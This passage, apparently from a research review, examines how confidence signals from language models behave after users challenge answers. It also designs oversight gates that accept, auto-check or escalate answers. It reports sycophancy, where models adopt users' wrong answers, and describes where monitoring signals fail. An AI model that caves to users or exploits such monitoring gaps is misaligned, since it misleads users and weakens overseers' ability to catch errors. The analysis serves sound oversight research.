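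A real effect could have gone undetected, since Sahoo estimates that finding a change as small as 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training may also have been too weak to overcome the original model's strong tendency to correct the user, which it did in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo doesn't report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training, so it is hard to say how sycophantic it became. The bonus also rewarded confident words, while the test measured the probabilities of letters.

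The test questions didn't involve a user either. A model's probabilities could be well calibrated when no one challenges its answers and lose that calibration as soon as someone disagrees, as Llama's likelihood did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Measuring ECE before and after an objection in all three versions would show whether training for agreement makes that loss worse.

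## Choosing a signal for oversight after pushback

After a user disputes or endorses an answer, an overseer can accept the model's current answer, check it automatically or send it to a person. The best choice depends on the probability q that the answer is wrong and on the loss from each option. Suppose, for illustration, that accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of 20 units, an automatic check incurs 1 and a person's review incurs 4. The automatic check catches half of all errors, and the person catches all of them.

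| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20q | q is below 0.1 |
| Check automatically | 1 + 10q | q is between 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Send to a person | 4 | q is above 0.3 |

These thresholds require a calibrated signal, because the overseer needs to know whether q is 0.05 or 0.25. If the overseer only wants to review the most doubtful fifth of the answers, a signal that ranks them well is enough. Pushback can damage both calibration and ranking.

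### A worked example

In this invented example, a gate accepts any answer whose sequence likelihood is above a fixed threshold. Before any challenge, it accepts 500 answers, of which 450 are right, so its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 90%. After users challenge the answers, the gate again accepts 500, but only 350 are right. Of the other 150, 100 are wrong answers that the model adopted from users and 50 are old errors. Precision has fallen to 70%, but an overseer who watched only the number of accepted answers would see no change.

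With the costs above, errors among the accepted answers cost 1,000 units before the challenge and 3,000 after it. If the overseer holds every changed answer for a person to check, this removes the 100 adopted errors and leaves 400 answers, of which 350 are right, so precision rises to 87.5%. The reviews cost 400 and the remaining errors 1,000, for a total of 1,400. The rule misses the 50 old errors because the model never changed those answers.

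The calculation assumes that none of the 350 right answers is a correction from a user. If 60 of them were, the rule would hold 160 answers instead of 100 and delay those 60 corrections. Precision among the rest would be 290 out of 340, or 85%, and the total cost would be 1,640. Holding changed answers is still worthwhile here, but the benefit shrinks as users become more reliable.

Tran didn't test this rule, but the published counts for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions show roughly what it would do without a likelihood gate. The table is a calculation from those counts and holds every answer that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

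| The challenge names | Accuracy, nothing held | Accuracy of answers not held | Wrong answers held | Right answers held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 44.5% | 52% | 30 | 0 |
| No answer | 30.0% | 41% | 71 | 12 |
| The right answer | 84.5% | 87% | 15 | 65 |

The rule would also hold answers that changed from one error to another, so accuracy among the rest could be somewhat higher. When users named the right answer, the rule would delay 65 corrections to catch at most 15 errors, most of which were scoring mistakes. In the other two rows, at least about half of the remaining answers are wrong, because the model kept most of its original errors. Holding changed answers therefore protects against errors that users introduce, but the overseer needs another signal for errors the model made on its own.

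### What each level of access allows

| Access | Before the challenge | After the challenge | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, agreement among samples | The same signals, whether the answer changed, and whether it matches the user's | One short call for a rating, often 10 to 100 for samples | Ratings cluster on a few values, and every new sample may repeat the user's answer |
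| Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood, P(True) | Likelihood of the first and current answers, P(True) | Little for the model's own reply, one short call for P(True) | Naming an answer makes it more likely, and some providers withhold the probabilities |
| Hidden states | Probe score, trained calibrator | The same signals at each turn | Access to the model's internals, labelled answers, and a new fit for each model | A probe may follow whichever answer the model keeps |

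Repeated sampling can be expensive even when the provider returns only text. Because of the cost, Guo and colleagues halved the samples per question for GPT-5.4 and used only 300 questions from each set.

The best argument for stated confidence is that an overseer can request it from any model. Kumaran notes that it is the only confidence measure available for many widely used systems. It also helps predict whether a model will answer or abstain. In the seven combinations of reasoning model and question set where both signals were available, stated confidence alone accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in abstention that the two signals together explained. Stated confidence could therefore help an overseer predict whether an agent will take an action, but it is weaker evidence about whether the action is right.

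A fall in stated confidence is also a poor warning sign, since Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after every main type of second message, including agreement. Sometimes there is no readable confidence figure, as with 96% of the truncated replies in tests of Qwen3, because the model had put the figure inside its reasoning.

An overseer with only text can also train a calibrator. Zhang and colleagues tested Apricot, which trains a separate, smaller language model to estimate accuracy from text. They gave it the original question and the model's current answer, leaving out the rest of the conversation. These are the calibration errors after one objection, with sequence likelihood computed from the same two pieces of text:

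| Model | ECE, Apricot | ECE, sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.117 | 0.247 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.092 | 0.103 |

Apricot needs labelled answers for training but doesn't need access to the model's probabilities or hidden states. The comparison covers short factual questions and reports only calibration, so it doesn't show how well Apricot picks out wrong answers.

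Token-based signals seem to track correctness better than stated ratings do, at least before any pushback. In Kumaran's four models without written reasoning, token probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of stated rating. When Kumaran used all the signals together to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the variation they explained, and the ratings added a median of 2%. An overseer who already has token probabilities for such a model therefore learns little more about correctness by asking for a rating.

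The advantage of token probabilities depends on the model and the conversation. It was inconsistent in the two reasoning models for which Kumaran had token probabilities. In Tran's experiment, sequence likelihood lost most of its ability to rank answers after users argued for wrong ones, while P(True) remained able to rank them. The evidence for using token probabilities after pushback therefore mostly supports P(True), and it comes mainly from one model.

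Hidden states give the most detailed information, but they haven't yet provided a reliable warning signal. A rise in Tran's frozen probe score was useless for screening Qwen2.5-7B's persistent errors because the score rose on nearly all of them. The second-turn score also failed to predict which errors would persist even after the user supplied the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.49 for Mistral-7B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, none clearly different from chance.

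MTCal, the calibrator that Zhang and colleagues trained on hidden states, was much better calibrated. But it gives one score for a whole reply, so it can't show which claim in a long answer is wrong.

### Which models return token probabilities

An overseer may be unable to get token probabilities from the commercial model they most want to check. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and two of the models don't offer that setting:

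| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

The September entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor the "none" setting. The guide covers models only up to GPT-6.1, so an overseer needs to check again for later releases.

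With the other three models, the overseer can get either reasoning or probabilities for a single reply, but not both. Turning reasoning off may change the answer, so the resulting probability doesn't measure confidence in the answer the model would have reached by reasoning.

One possible workaround is to let the model reason, then show the finished answer to the same model in a second call with reasoning off and read the probability it assigns to "true". For GPT-6 Astra, a different model would have to judge the answer, so the probability would be a second opinion rather than a measure of Astra's confidence. The experiments on pushback used other models and don't directly support either arrangement.

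The available signals also depend on the interface. OpenAI's log-probability field covers only text the model generates, so an overseer can use it to get the probability of a new verdict but not of an old answer placed in the prompt. An overseer who runs an open-weight model can get both.

Some developers have had trouble getting log-probabilities even with reasoning off. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted them as a confidence signal received an empty list after requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describes a request that worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini. These reports concern older models, but they are a reason to confirm that a model returns log-probabilities before building a gate that depends on them.

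OpenAI's restriction doesn't apply to every reasoning model. Kumaran obtained option probabilities from Gemini 3 Flash during or after its reasoning. But Kumaran works at Google DeepMind, so outside customers may not be able to get the same figures.

### Practices with some direct evidence

Calibration clearly helps in challenged conversations for the kinds of challenge researchers have tested. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, most of MTCal's benefit came from Zhang and colleagues' choice to compute its training targets from the accuracy at each turn instead of pooling the turns.

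The training data should presumably also include examples of users agreeing with the model, making wrong suggestions and offering valid corrections. The mix should resemble the behavior of the system's real users, since Sicilia and colleagues' results depended heavily on how often users were right.

Direct evidence also supports scoring the current answer against the original question, without the later conversation. When Zhang and colleagues did this for up to five turns, the ECE of sequence likelihood stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 for Llama, 0.09 and 0.11 for Gemma, and 0.20 and 0.25 for Qwen. Leaving out the conversation prevented most of the deterioration but didn't fix a signal that was poorly calibrated from the start.

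We can also infer that an overseer should compare the probabilities the model assigns to its first and current answers, given only the original question. If "Neptune" gets 0.70 and "Uranus" 0.20, a switch to "Uranus" deserves a check. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the switch is less surprising. However, a valid correction will also get a low probability if the model was confidently wrong.

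When models were asked for P(True) after pushback, its ranking of answers held up in Tran's test, but its calibration usually got worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An overseer could therefore use P(True) to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't treat a value of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right without recalibrating it.

Zhang and colleagues included the conversation when they measured P(True), so the case for leaving the user's objection out of a separate call is inferred from other results. Leaving it out should stop the objection from influencing the verdict, but it would also discard any evidence the user supplied. If the user pasted a page from an astronomy textbook, the overseer could include the page and leave out "I'm sure you're wrong."

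There is partial support for seeking evidence that bears on the answer. In one of Tran's tests, Llama-3-8B was given a retrieved passage with each trivia question. Filtering out passages that didn't contain the right answer reduced Tran's measure of harm from 17.9% to 3.8% and raised the net gain from 15.9 to 27.4 answers per 100 questions. The benefit was mixed on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

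Tran's filter repaired few errors when it wasn't given the right answer, so it might work better to retrieve passages about both the first and current answers and have a separate checker compare them. This too is an inference, because Tran didn't test using a model to judge retrieved evidence.

### Practices that rest mainly on inference

An overseer should save a confidence reading before the user replies, since asking the model for its confidence later may only show how it responds to the challenge. Recomputing an internal reading later can also fail. When Tran tried to reproduce the hidden states of first answers, the new states had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the stored ones, below the 0.95 that the check required.

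The saved reading can help predict a change of answer, though not in every model. In economics, Guo and colleagues' seven models switched answers on an average of 10.1% of questions when all the earlier samples had agreed and 37.6% when they hadn't. But for OLMo 3.1 32B on medical treatment, the rates were 10.9% and 11.0%. The reading applies only to the first answer, so the overseer can't use it for a new one.

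Recording changes of answer separately from confidence takes almost no extra work and requires only the text of the conversation. The record should include the model's answers before and after the pushback, whether the user named the new answer, and whether the user supplied evidence. A confidence score alone doesn't capture this information. For example, a score of 0.9 could belong to an answer the model has kept throughout or to one it has just copied from the user.

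An overseer can use the saved reading together with the record of changes. If the answer hasn't changed and the user has supplied no evidence, the pre-challenge reading is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to accept the answer. If the model abandons a confident answer after a bare assertion, a person should review the case when an error would have serious consequences. If the user has supplied a source, checking it automatically may be enough and would delay fewer genuine corrections than human review. Overseers would need to test these rules on their own conversations, including ones where the user is right, before relying on them.
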